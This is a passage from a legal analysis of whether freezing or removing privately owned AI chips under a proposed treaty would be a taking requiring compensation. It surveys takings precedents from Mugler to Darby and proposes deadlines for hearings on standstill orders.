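| 106 at the latest | Give notice of removal | Contest the removal before it happens |
| 120 | End the order, unless removal has begun | Resume normal use if it has not |

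*Hodel* supports the decision on day 5, since the Supreme Court found five days fast enough for a mine that had stopped work entirely. The decision on day 14 matches the usual length of a temporary restraining order. It also leaves time for an oral hearing before most of the freeze has passed, which avoids the problem in *Barry*. Giving the owner the evidence on day 2 follows *Ralls*, although that court did not require a summary of the classified part. Officials should bear the burden of proof because they have the register and the inspection reports, and an owner can hardly prove that it has no other chips.

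The statute has to settle who loses if the agency misses a deadline. Releasing 10,000 H100s because a hearing officer was ill would be reckless, but keeping a small studio's chips switched off for the same reason would be unfair. For a large cluster, the statute could send the case automatically to a federal judge, who could extend the restrictions for another 14 days. For a small one, the restrictions on use would lapse and only the ban on transfers would remain.

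An official reachable by phone should be able to correct obvious errors on the first day. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's 48-hour limit, a company that received its order on a Friday evening would have to object by Sunday evening. The chip timetable gives owners three days. Adding a day for weekends would do little harm, because the transfer ban already applies and the clusters that could do the most damage are already restricted.

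The notice on day 106 comes 14 days before the end, in line with the treaty draft's notice period for transfers. The hearing that follows should be fuller than the one on day 10, because the government can no longer plead urgency. By then the chips are under seal, inspectors have their serial numbers, and nobody can use them for a prohibited run while a judge considers the case. In *Calero-Toledo*, the Court excused the lack of notice because the yacht might disappear, but a successful freeze removes that danger. An owner whose chips were frozen without warning should therefore be able to contest their removal before it happens.

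## The view that a freeze is regulation and needs no payment

A fair hearing decides whether officials may freeze an owner's chips, but not who bears the cost. That depends on whether the freeze is a taking. In a physical taking, the government occupies, seizes or appropriates property, and it normally owes payment however great the public benefit. A regulatory taking is a rule that restricts property so severely that a court treats it like an appropriation. Most rules are far less severe, and the government owes nothing for the losses they cause.

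People who see a freeze as regulation would argue that the company with 10,000 H100s still owns them after a standstill order and keeps them in its own building. The government neither uses the chips nor gives them to anyone else. It only stops a use that might harm everyone, as American governments have done with breweries, brickyards and mines without paying the owners. They would add that nearly every law costs somebody money, and a government that had to cover all such losses could hardly impose an embargo or ban a weedkiller. The freeze is also temporary, and if officials later remove the chips, they can pay for the removal then.

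### The Penn Central test

Courts decide most claims of regulatory taking by the Penn Central test, which comes from a dispute over Grand Central Terminal in New York. The station's owner wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above it, and a developer had agreed to pay at least $3 million a year for the space once the tower was finished. The city had declared the station a landmark and refused permission. In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the city owed nothing. The Court weighed the economic loss, how far the rule upset the expectations on which the owner had invested, and the character of the government's action, but it gave no formula for combining these factors.

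The economic loss is a share of the whole property's value. The station's owner could not treat the airspace above the roof as a separate property that the city had taken entirely. For the company with 10,000 H100s, a 120-day power-down costs about 8 percent of the chips' value. Measured by revenue, the loss is larger. If each chip would have earned $2 an hour, the company forgoes

10,000 × $2 × 24 × 120 ≈ $58 million,

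which is still under a fifth of the chips' $310 million price. Owners have lost far more without payment. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking cut the value of a brickyard from about $800,000 to $60,000, and the owner got nothing. The chip company would rather compare its loss with the 120 days alone, during which it loses everything, but the Court rejected a similar argument about a building moratorium in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002).

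An owner's expectations count most when the government has made a promise. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto had given EPA trade secrets in order to register its pesticides. The statute guaranteed confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, and the Court held that disclosing secrets submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for secrets submitted before or after, because it had no such guarantee. Nobody has promised chip owners that they may always run their chips. Large AI companies also routinely list new regulation as a risk in their filings to investors, which makes it harder for them to claim that a freeze surprised them. But a company that bought chips in 2024 could fairly say that it expected rules about safety testing or exports, not an order to switch everything off.

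The character of the government's action favours the owner if officials physically invade the property, and the government if a public programme adjusts benefits and burdens across the economy. A freeze on every covered cluster looks like a public programme, but it looks more like a physical invasion once inspectors arrive to seal the chips. The owner's best answer comes from *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), in which the Court said that the Takings Clause exists to stop the government from making a few people bear burdens that the public should share. The owner can argue that a freeze does this because large clusters have few owners and everyone else would get the benefit.

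Owners rarely win under this test. A loss of 8 percent would defeat most claims regardless of the other factors, so a chip owner's lawyer would try hard to have the freeze classed as a physical taking instead.

### Whisky and beer

Liquor owners made many of these arguments more than a century ago. Kansas banned brewing a few years after Peter Mugler built his brewery, and the building's value fell from $10,000 to $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that a ban on using property in a way the legislature considers harmful is not a taking.

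Congress went further in November 1918, ten days after the armistice with Germany. It banned the sale of spirits for drinking after 30 June 1919, until the army had demobilised. A distiller with whisky in a Kentucky warehouse argued that Congress had taken its stock. In *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries & Warehouse Co.* (1919), Justice Louis Brandeis wrote for a unanimous Court that the government had appropriated nothing. Owners had seven months and nine days to sell, and could still export their whisky or sell it for other purposes. The result was the same even for whisky that was too young to sell at a good price in that time.

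A chip freeze could hardly offer the same terms, since seven months to sell would defeat its purpose and export is one of the things it must prevent. *Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920) therefore helps the government more. In October 1919 Congress extended the wartime ban to any drink with at least half a percent of alcohol, with immediate effect. Ruppert, a New York brewer, had stocks of 2.75 percent beer that it said could not make anybody drunk. The Court ruled against Ruppert 5–4, holding that Congress could decide whether a law should start at once and that a permissible restriction had merely lowered the beer's value. Congress could also ban harmless beer if that made the ban on stronger drink easier to enforce.

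The film studio with forty graphics cards is in much the same position as Ruppert. Its cards may be harmless, but a rule that excused every owner who claimed to be rendering animation would be very hard to enforce. But Ruppert could still use its brewery to make weaker drinks. A chip owner also keeps part of its business under a transfer ban or a workload limit, but not under a power-down.

### The closed gold mines

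The nearest precedent for a power-down is the order at issue in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958). By 1942 American copper mines were short of machinery and skilled workers, and officials hoped that closing gold mines would send their miners to copper. On 8 October 1942 the War Production Board issued Limitation Order L-208. Operators of nonessential gold mines had to start closing immediately, stop breaking new ore within 7 days and stop everything except upkeep within 60 days. They also had to keep records for at least two years and show them to inspectors on request. The Board exempted the smallest mines, and other operators could appeal by letter if they faced exceptional hardship.

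Six weeks later the Board barred owners from selling certain machinery without permission and required them to submit an itemised list of it. L-208 thus had most elements of a standstill order, but not the seals. It lasted almost 1,000 days, until 30 June 1945, which is more than eight times the 120 days in the treaty draft.

Six mining companies won in the Court of Claims, which heard compensation claims against the federal government at the time. That court considered the order arbitrary, and the government estimated that it might owe between $30 million and $60 million. The Supreme Court reversed 7–2. Justice Harold Burton wrote that the government had not occupied, used or taken possession of the mines or their equipment. The Board had made a reasoned decision that gold mining wasted resources the war needed, and the owners' losses were incidental to lawful regulation. The Court upheld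 the order even though fewer gold miners than hoped had moved to other metal mines. Twenty years later, in *Penn Central*, the Court cited this decision for the idea that each case depends on its own circumstances.

Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only justice who thought that the Constitution required payment; Justice Felix Frankfurter also dissented, but over the meaning of a statute. Harlan wrote that L-208 was the only wartime order that by its terms made a lawful and productive industry shut down. The government wanted the mines idle so that the miners would leave, and it got that without taking possession, which would have added nothing. Harlan did not think payment should depend on the "ceremonial step of planting the American flag", as officials had done when they took over coal mines in 1943.

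Harlan's argument applies even better to chips. The Board closed the gold mines to get miners for copper, whereas a standstill order aims only to keep the chips idle and in place. A lower court would still have to follow the majority, but an owner could point to two differences. First, the majority judged the closure in the context of total war, when regulation touched almost everyone, while a treaty freeze would probably come in peacetime. Second, the gold stayed in the ground, while chips lose value every month. The second difference is smaller than it looks, because the government held gold at $35 an ounce while wages rose, so an ounce mined after the war earned its owner less.

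However, a court decided that a wartime freeze on raw silk was a taking and ordered compensation. The order kept the silk in its owners' hands until the government requisitioned it. The Court of Claims discussed the case in its gold-mine ruling, according to vLex's *Central Eureka Mining Company v. United States*. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, but the reversal concerned only the gold mines, whose machinery nobody requisitioned. If officials freeze chips to collect them, the silk order may be the better comparison.

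### Eagle feathers and beachfront lots

*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) gives the government its best support for a ban on selling chips. Federal rules prohibited the sale of parts of eagles and other protected birds, even birds killed before the law protected them. Dealers in Native American artefacts decorated with old feathers argued that the ban had taken their stock. The Court disagreed, without dissent. Justice William Brennan compared ownership to a bundle of rights and held that destroying one of them is not a taking if the owner keeps the rest. The dealers could still possess the artefacts, transport them, give them away, leave them to their heirs or charge people to look at them. Brennan called lost profits, without any physical restriction on the property, "a slender reed" for a takings claim.

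A temporary ban on selling H100s is milder than the feather ban in *Allard*, which was permanent and removed the main way to make money from the artefacts. A chip owner under a transfer ban can still use the chips to serve customers. In *Horne* (2015), the Court distinguished *Allard* because the dealers had kept their property, as the chip owner would.

*Allard* gives this view much less support when the freeze includes a power-down. The owner may keep its chips but cannot run, sell, lend or move them, and exhibiting them would probably earn little. The owner is left with bare title and the prospect of using the chips later. Sealing the circuit breakers is also a physical restriction, and there was none in *Allard*.

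*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) is better known for helping owners, but part of it supports the government. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in 1986, and two years later the state prohibited him from building houses on them. The Court held that a rule which leaves land with no economic use is a taking, unless older principles of property or nuisance law already prohibited the use the owner wants. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that personal property is different because states have long controlled commerce closely, so its owners should know that a new rule "might even render [it] economically worthless". A government lawyer would quote this passage because chips are personal property.

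Scalia added that the warning holds at least where the property is productive only through sale or manufacture for sale. That describes feathers, whisky and the unsold H100s in a distributor's warehouse, but a data centre makes its money by running chips. The passage therefore supports an unpaid freeze on sales better than an unpaid freeze on use, though Scalia did not write that stopping productive use always requires payment.

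### Blocked assets

Owners of blocked assets have done even worse in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Responses to International Conflict and Terrorism*, judges have rejected every takings claim over the freezing of foreign assets, though they have occasionally warned that a freeze might become a taking if it lasts too long. The paper also lists failed claims by two American charities, the Holy Land Foundation and Global Relief.

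The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for compensation claims against the federal government, gave the fullest explanation of this view in *Chris Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002). Paradissiotis, a Cypriot businessman, held options to buy 2,250 shares in his American employer at $20.91 each. He also sat on the board of a company that Libya controlled, so in 1991 the Treasury listed him as a Libyan agent and froze his assets. He asked for permission to exercise the options before they expired, but the Treasury refused, and they became worthless in March 1997.

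Paradissiotis accepted the freeze but argued that the Treasury should have let him exercise the options and then held the proceeds in a blocked account. The Federal Circuit rejected this argument, relying on an 1870 opinion in which the Supreme Court observed that a tariff, an embargo or a war can make valuable property almost worthless, and that nobody had ever supposed the government must pay for the loss. The Federal Circuit held that measures serving substantial national security interests may damage contract interests without taking them.

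A chip owner might similarly ask to run approved jobs during the freeze and put the earnings in escrow. *Paradissiotis* suggests that the government could refuse without owing anything, even though the chips were losing value.

But the Federal Circuit had two reasons that would not apply to most chip owners. Sanctions are meant to hurt their targets and would fail if the targets could claim the money back, whereas a treaty freeze is not meant to make a university or a film studio poorer. Paradissiotis also took a known risk by joining the board in 1990, when the Libyan rules were already four years old, unlike a company that bought its chips before anyone proposed a freeze. The court's general principle might still cover that company, but the principle concerned contracts and expectations, and courts may protect physical goods more strictly.

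### Nuclear licences and nuclear material

Nuclear law already treats stopping an activity differently from collecting the material. Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act (*Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* in the U.S. Code) applies once Congress declares a war or a national emergency. The nuclear regulator may then suspend any licence, recapture special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) or order a licensed plant to operate. The government must pay just compensation for damage caused by recapturing material or operating a plant, but the section provides none for suspending a licence. The regulator's rule, *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency* in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes the same distinction.

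This arrangement gives supporters of an unpaid freeze a very close model. A standstill order resembles suspension, since the owner keeps the equipment but may not run it, and removal resembles recapture. Congress could copy the arrangement into a chip statute and pay owners only from the day removal begins.

However, reading section 108 as an interpretation of the Fifth Amendment would be risky. An owner can still sue under the Constitution when a statute does not mention payment. Nuclear companies also accepted the possibility of suspension when they applied for their licences, and chip owners never had to accept such a condition. When Congress wrote the section in 1954, the government owned all special nuclear material in the country, and private ownership became legal only in 1964. Congress was therefore promising to pay for damage the government caused by retrieving its own property,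 which looks more like a policy choice than a constitutional duty.

### Dangerous property

If chips count as dangerous property, the government might avoid paying for their removal as well as for the freeze. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia's state entomologist ordered a landowner to cut down ornamental red cedars because they carried a fungus that ruined nearby apple orchards. The trees were legal and did their owner no harm. The Court held unanimously that the state could destroy them to save the more valuable apples. The landowner could keep the timber and got $100 to cover the cost of felling the trees, but nothing for their loss.

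Chips are harder to describe as dangerous. The same H100 can train a prohibited model or render a cartoon, and under the treaty draft, chips are meant to keep running existing models. Governments have also encouraged companies to buy them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres, and many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. An owner could reasonably ask how equipment that the government was encouraging companies to buy a year earlier became a public danger.

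Under *Lucas*, a legislature cannot avoid paying for a total loss simply by calling the use harmful, because, as Scalia noted, almost any restriction can be described as preventing harm. It has to show that existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. But one of Scalia's examples helps the government. If the owner of a nuclear power station discovered that it stood on an earthquake fault, the state could order the owner to remove the plant without paying, even though building it had been lawful. MIRI's researchers would say that AI developers are in much the same position, but the AI case is weaker because geologists can show a court the fault, while experts still disagree about whether a larger training run would be catastrophic. On this ground, a workload limit would be easier to defend than a power-down, since it stops only the use suspected of being dangerous.

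### Bump stocks

Bump stock owners had to give up their property completely, and the courts still awarded them nothing. A bump stock uses a rifle's recoil to let it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman using them killed 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the Justice Department issued a rule classifying them as machine guns, which Congress had banned private citizens from acquiring since 1986. According to the opinion in *McCutchen v. United States* (FindLaw), owners had until 26 March 2019 to destroy the devices or surrender them to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). Roy McCutchen and a Kentucky gun shop destroyed theirs and sued for compensation.

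The trial judge in *McCutchen et al v. USA* (Court of Federal Claims, 2019) dismissed the case, holding that the rule protected public safety under the police power, the government's general authority to protect health and safety, and so took nothing for public use. If that were a complete answer, both a chip freeze and removal would be easy to defend.

The Federal Circuit agreed in October 2021 that the owners should lose, but declined to adopt her reasoning. The Supreme Court has said that "public use" in the Takings Clause has the same scope as the police power. The Federal Circuit therefore saw a problem with exempting every exercise of the police power from payment, because no takings would be left for the government to pay for. Government lawyers suggested limiting the exemption to "core police powers", but did not define the term.

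The court relied instead on the 1986 ban. Every bump stock covered by the rule was newer than the ban, so the owners had never had a right to keep what the statute, validly interpreted, prohibited. Between 2008 and 2017 ATF had written ten letters saying that certain bump stocks were legal. These did not help the owners because ATF's public handbook warned that it could correct such letters, according to FindLaw's copy of the opinion. Tax breaks and quick permits for data centres would probably count for even less, since they don't address whether the chips will stay legal to run. On the same day the court rejected a companion claim by the Modern Sportsman and other bump-stock owners for the same reasons, as the Fed Circuit Blog's *Opinions Orders October 1 2021* (2021) records.

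One judge, Evan Wallach, would have decided both cases on the police power. His view would help the government defend a freeze on chips, but he was thinking of "dangerous and unusual weapons", and graphics cards are not dangerous or unusual.

The majority's reasoning gives little support to a freeze on chips that people already own. When they bought the chips, no statute banned them from running or selling H100s domestically. The government might cite the Defense Production Act or IEEPA, which are decades older than any AI chip. But the Federal Circuit stressed that the machine-gun ban was very specific, and noted its earlier view that broad laws authorising future regulation do not limit an owner's title.

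In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court then ruled 6–3 that a bump stock does not turn a rifle into a machine gun, so ATF had no power to issue the rule. The court in *McCutchen* had assumed that the rule was valid because the owners had not disputed it. Since bump stocks are not machine guns, the 1986 ban never limited the owners' title to them, and the reason given in *McCutchen* for denying payment no longer fits the facts. The general principle in *McCutchen* still stands, because the *Cargill* opinion concerned the meaning of the statute and did not mention compensation.

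*Cargill* also does not guarantee that bump-stock owners will be paid. Courts have traditionally required a takings claim to rest on an authorised government act. The usual remedy for an unlawful order is a court order blocking it, which is little use to someone who has already destroyed the property. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit was more generous to landlords seeking payment for the federal eviction ban. It held that officials acting in good faith within their general duties can cause a taking even if they misread their powers.

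This makes it risky to stretch an old statute to cover a chip freeze. If a president froze American-owned chips under the Defense Production Act and lost in court after two months, the owners might claim compensation for the time the chips stood idle. A new, specific statute would avoid most of that risk for chips bought after it passed, because buyers would acquire them subject to a possible freeze. If chips last about four years, most of those in use would have been bought under the statute within a few years of its passage, but owners who bought earlier could still argue that Congress had changed the terms after they paid.

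## The view that a freeze is itself a taking

Chip owners would reply that legal title alone is worth little while officials decide who may run, sell or move the chips. If federal marshals had carried the same chips to a government warehouse, hardly anyone would deny that the government had taken them. A freeze gives the government much the same control but leaves the chips in the owner's building, where the owner must store them without compensation and pay for the rent, insurance and guards.

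The purpose of the freeze also supports the owners' argument. A standstill order keeps chips in place so that officials can collect them, whereas Kansas had no plans for Peter Mugler's brewery once it had stopped him brewing. On this view, the taking starts when the owner loses control of the chips, and their removal months later only completes it. If the taking started only at removal, the government could delay paying by freezing the chips first, and they would be worth less by the time it paid.

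A government that wants the chips could take them openly on the first day. *"OK Google" Play the National Anthem* (Rudy, 2021) proposed a statute for seizing advanced technology. The government would become the owner as soon as it filed a declaration in court and deposited its own estimate of a fair price. The former owner could ask the court for that money at once and would earn interest on anything still owed. Rudy, a Marine Corps lawyer, wanted the armed forces to use the technology, but the procedure would work equally well for chips that nobody is meant to use.

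A court that found the freeze to be a taking would normally order compensation for the owner but leave the freeze in place.

### Why the public benefit does not count

Courts weigh the public benefit under the Penn Central test, but they do not weigh it when the taking is physical. In that case, the Supreme Court wrote in 2021, "The government must pay for what it takes."

In *Horne*, the 2015 raisin case described below, Chief Justice John Roberts traced the rule to Magna Carta, which in 1215 barred the king's officers from taking anyone's corn without paying immediately, unless the seller agreed to wait. He added that Americans resented both armies for seizing their goods during the Revolutionary War.

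There is also a good reason to leave the public benefit out when deciding whether the owner is owed compensation. The government may take property only for a public use, so the benefit already counts in deciding whether the taking is lawful. A road to a hospital may save hundreds of lives, but the county still pays the farmer for the land under it. If removing AI chips prevents a catastrophe, the public gains far more than the chips are worth and can afford to buy them.

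The other, practical reason is that physical takings are rarer and easier to recognise than rules that lower a property's value, so courts can insist on payment for them without stopping ordinary regulation. How a court classifies a measure can therefore determine whether the owner is compensated. An owner whose claim for an 8 percent loss fails the Penn Central test might be paid in full under the physical rule.

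The physical rule also has exceptions, as in the red cedar case, *Miller v. Schoene*. In *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), prosecutors had seized about $150,000 worth of prescription drugs as evidence against a pharmacy. The wholesaler, which was not accused of a crime, said it still owned the drugs, and they expired while the government held them. The Federal Circuit held that the government owed nothing because it had seized them to enforce the criminal law. A seal on a rack may therefore be a seizure under the Fourth Amendment without being a taking under the Fifth. An owner who has honestly declared its chips can reply that there is no crime to investigate and that the chips are not evidence.

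### The paper mill at Niagara Falls

*International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931) is useful to chip owners because the government idled a factory without entering it. The company had a mill at Niagara Falls and the right to draw 730 cubic feet of water a second from a power company's canal. In December 1917 the Secretary of War requisitioned all the electricity the power company could produce, because other firms needed it for war work. To produce that much, the power company had to use the mill's water too, so the mill had none from early February until the end of November 1918.

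Government lawyers said the United States had requisitioned electricity from the power company and had taken nothing from the mill. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes disagreed, writing that the mill owner's right was to use the water and that, once all of it had gone elsewhere, it was hard to see "what more the Government could do to take the use". The Court ordered compensation even though the owner had kept its building, machines and legal right to the water.

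A chip owner would say that a power-down takes the use of its chips just as completely. The weakness in this argument is that the government got the water for other factories, while nobody gets the use of a frozen chip. A court that cared only about the owner's loss might ignore this difference, and Holmes had written in an earlier case that compensation depends on what the owner has lost, not on what the taker has gained, but that rule was about how much to pay once there has been a taking.

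Cloud tenants would find it harder than owners to prove a taking. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate at a good price, and the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output before delivery. The Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, which it had only frustrated. A start-up that buys computing time by the hour is in Omnia's position. One that leases 500 identified H100s for two years could argue that it has a property right in their use, as the paper company had in its water.

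### A flag over a coal mine

When a national coal strike threatened war production in the spring of 1943, President Roosevelt ordered the Interior Secretary to take possession of the mines. The government held the Pewee Coal Company's mine from 1 May to 12 October. Work in the mine changed very little, and the company's managers stayed on as agents of the government, which required them to fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property!"

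The government later argued that it had never taken the mine. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that it had to pay the company $2,241.26. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four of the five, took the flags and the formal announcements at face value, since the government had told the country that it was in possession. Justice Stanley Reed, the fifth vote, agreed that there had been a taking but would have paid only for losses that the government caused. In this case, those losses came from a wage concession that the company had made on federal instructions.

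The government had to pay Pewee but not the owners of the gold mines, because it had taken at least nominal possession of Pewee's mine but had only ordered the gold mines to close.

Possession seems to be something the government can take mostly through paperwork, so the wording of a standstill order could decide who pays. An order that placed the chips "in the custody of the United States" and made the data-centre manager a federal agent would resemble *Pewee*. An order that told the owner to switch off its chips and keep them where they are would resemble the gold-mine order, even though the chips would be idle in both cases. Government lawyers would choose the second wording. Owners would then have to show that officials had taken possession in practice, for example by holding the only keys to the racks.

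### A cable box on a roof

Jean Loretto bought a five-storey apartment building in Manhattan in 1971 and later found that a cable television company had installed equipment on it. The equipment included a cable on the roof, less than half an inch thick and about 30 feet long, with two metal boxes and some smaller fittings. State law required landlords to allow this, and a state commission had set the usual payment at one dollar.

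In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a permanent physical occupation is a taking, however small and whatever public interest it serves. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the result could not depend on whether the equipment was "bigger than a breadbox". When a stranger occupies an owner's space, the owner cannot use it or keep the stranger out, and a buyer could not use it either.

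The case gives chip owners limited help. Marshall confined the rule to permanent occupations and said that temporary invasions require a more complicated weighing of the circumstances. He also distinguished laws that make landlords install mailboxes, smoke detectors or fire extinguishers, because a landlord owns that equipment and decides where to put it. A chip statute could likewise make owners buy and install their own power meters. Loretto's claim was also about the space on her roof, while most of a chip owner's loss comes from idle machines that nobody has occupied.

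### Raisins

Until 2015 it was unclear whether the physical rule protected movable goods as strongly as land. The question reached the Supreme Court because of a federal programme, dating from the 1940s, that kept raisin prices up by holding part of the crop off the open market. Each year a committee of growers and others in the industry decided how much to hold back, setting the share at 47 percent in 2002–03 and 30 percent in 2003–04. The government became the owner of these raisins and could sell them abroad, give them to schools or dispose of them in other ways. Growers were entitled to a share of any profit left over, but in one of the two years there was none.

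Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew and packed raisins in California, refused to take part. When government trucks arrived, the Hornes turned them away. The Department of Agriculture fined them about $480,000 for the missing raisins and added a penalty of just over $200,000.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), eight justices agreed that the programme was a physical taking. Roberts wrote that the government must pay "when it takes your car, just as when it takes your home". He also limited the passage in *Lucas* about personal property, writing that owners may have to expect harsh regulation of their goods but do not expect the government to take the goods away. The programme was a taking even though the growers kept a claim to a share of the profits, because a physical taking does not have to remove all of the property's value.

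After *Horne*, it would be difficult to argue that removing an owner's chips is not a physical taking, unless the owner keeps title and can use them remotely, as the treaty draft proposes. But *Horne* weakens the owners' case that the freeze is also a taking. Roberts accepted that the government could have limited how many raisins growers sold without physically taking any, even if the growers lost the same amount of money, because the Constitution is concerned with means as well as ends. A government lawyer would say that a standstill order is this kind of limit, because the government has neither removed the chips nor taken title to them.

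The owners' best reply is that Roberts had in mind a ban on selling some raisins. A grower under such a ban can still eat the unsold raisins, keep them for next year or feed them to pigs. A power-down forbids every use of the chips and also forbids moving them, which begins to resemble custody. No Supreme Court decision has accepted that argument for goods that stay in their owner's hands, and the gold-mine decision weighs against it.

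### Organisers at a strawberry nursery

In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that California had taken property from growers by giving outsiders a right to enter. A state regulation gave union organisers access to farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. Organisers had entered Cedar Point Nursery, a strawberry grower in northern California, in October 2015.

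Two parts of the reasoning help chip owners. The Court treated the right to keep others out as property in itself, so the growers did not have to show that the visits had caused them any loss. It also held that a physical appropriation is a taking whether it is permanent or temporary, and that its duration affects only the amount owed. This second holding removes some of the uncertainty *Loretto* left about temporary occupations, and it weakens the claim that a freeze needs no payment because it will end.

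Roberts then listed three kinds of entry that are not takings. An isolated trespass is at most an ordinary civil wrong. Officials may also enter where the owner never had a right to refuse, for instance to stop a nuisance or carry out a lawful search. The government may also ask for access in return for a benefit such as a permit, as long as the access is related to the benefit and proportionate to its effects. He expected most health and safety inspections to meet these conditions, such as federal inspections of pesticides and nuclear material.

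Inspectors who come to read serial numbers would probably fit one of these exceptions, especially with a warrant. The third is less secure for chips than for plutonium, which requires a licence. Congress could require a licence for chips too, but *Horne* limits how far that would help. The government argued in that case that growers gave up some of their raisins in return for permission to sell the rest, much as Monsanto had given up trade secrets to register its pesticides. Roberts answered that selling produce is not a special government benefit, and wrote that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A court would have to decide whether graphics cards are more like pesticides or raisins, and it might decide differently for a frontier laboratory than for a film studio.

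These exceptions concern people entering the premises, so they do not settle whether the government owes anything for the months the owner cannot use its chips after the inspectors have left.

### Tenants whom landlords could not evict

*Darby*, the case about the federal eviction ban, comes closest to treating a temporary standstill as a physical taking. On 4 September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords from evicting tenants who had stopped paying rent and swore they were in financial hardship. The tenants still owed the rent, and landlords could start a court case but could not remove them. Congress extended the order by a month, and the CDC then extended it several times. It lasted almost a year, until the Supreme Court let a lower court's ruling against it take effect in August 2021.

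The landlords gave up any argument under the Penn Central test and claimed only a physical taking. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed their case in 2022 because the CDC had acted without legal authority. In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Prost (2024) reinstated it for a 2–1 majority of the Federal Circuit. She reasoned that if a state takes property by making a farm admit organisers for a few hours, the federal government also does so by making a landlord house people who do not pay.

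The government relied on *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), in which mobile-home park owners challenged rent control. The Supreme Court found no physical taking because the owners had invited their tenants in and could still evict those who did not pay. Prost answered that an invitation does not last for ever, and that the CDC had banned the kind of eviction that the law in *Yee* allowed. The government also warned that any law that slowed an eviction would now be a taking. She replied that an outright national ban was highly unusual, and declined to rule on milder measures.

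A chip owner would quote *Darby* to argue that the government can physically take property by forbidding the owner to do something. But the owners in *Darby* were forbidden to evict tenants, whereas a standstill order does not make the chip owner accept anyone on the premises except an occasional inspector. The government would rely on *Horne*'s distinction between appropriation and regulation, which Prost repeated in *Darby*.

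The company that owns the building may have a better claim than the company that owns the chips. Suppose a start-up rents space for its servers and stops paying because the freeze has cut off its income. The landlord would normally disconnect the servers and have them removed. Under a standstill order nobody may move them, so the landlord has to keep a non-paying customer's equipment in its building, which is very nearly what happened in *Darby*. No court has considered such a claim. Congress could avoid such claims cheaply by paying the rent for frozen racks or by letting landlords move them under supervision.

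If the president misuses an old statute, *Darby* may also help owners less than they expect, because its allowance for good-faith mistakes does not cover actions Congress has forbidden. Prost distinguished older cases in which Congress had set a clear limit, including one where a statute allowed the alleged taking only in war or a special national emergency. IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest might be such a limit. If so, the university with fifty H100s could have a Treasury freeze struck down but could not collect compensation for the months its chips were frozen.

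Judge Timothy Dyk would apply that result to every order that goes beyond an agency's statute. He wrote in his dissent that the landlords should have asked a court to stop the ban, which they never did, and he estimated the government's possible liability at about $50 billion. He did not decide whether the ban was a physical taking, so only two judges ruled on that question.

### After the ruling

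The full Federal Circuit declined to rehear *Darby* on 6 June 2025. Judge Raymond Chen agreed but asked the Supreme Court for guidance, because he thought both readings of the authority requirement were reasonable. Dyk dissented again and cited a footnote in a 2025 ruling by another federal appeals court that rejected the majority's approach. The Solicitor General attached these opinions to the *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025), which asked the Supreme Court for more time to consider an appeal.

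*DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), an article for the National Apartment Association, reports that the government let the deadline to appeal pass on 3 November 2025. The California Apartment Association also reports that the government chose not to appeal. Poist expected the two sides to negotiate a formula for damages once the case returned to the Court of Federal Claims. Other landlords could join the case until August 2026.

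By May 2026 more than 1,500 owners had joined and were in settlement talks with the Justice Department, according to the Associated Press' *Landlords want to be paid for pandemic losses* (2026). They hoped for as much as $1.5 billion, an average of roughly $1 million each, though one had lost over $14.5 million. They appear not to have settled by late November. Even the full sum would be a small part of Dyk's $50 billion, mainly because most landlords never sued.

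Other courts have ruled against landlords. A federal appeals court in California relied on *Yee* to reject a claim over Los Angeles's eviction ban, though another appeals court had allowed a similar claim against Minnesota. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the Los Angeles case, *GHP Management*. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented and blamed the conflict between the appeals courts on the Supreme Court's inconsistent decisions, according to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Won't Be Taking on This Takings Case*. Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed* reports that a federal judge in Seattle has since dismissed a suit over eviction bans in Washington state because rules for landlords and tenants are generally not physical takings.

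This disagreement matters less for a federal chip freeze than it seems, because almost any large claim would end up in the Federal Circuit, where *Darby* is binding. If a state froze the chips, the owner's chances would depend more on where its data centre was.

### What the government would owe

If a court found that a freeze had taken the chips temporarily, the government would usually owe their rental value, which is what a willing renter would have paid a willing owner for the period of the freeze. It would not have to buy the chips. Courts explained what goes into rental value in two wartime cases.

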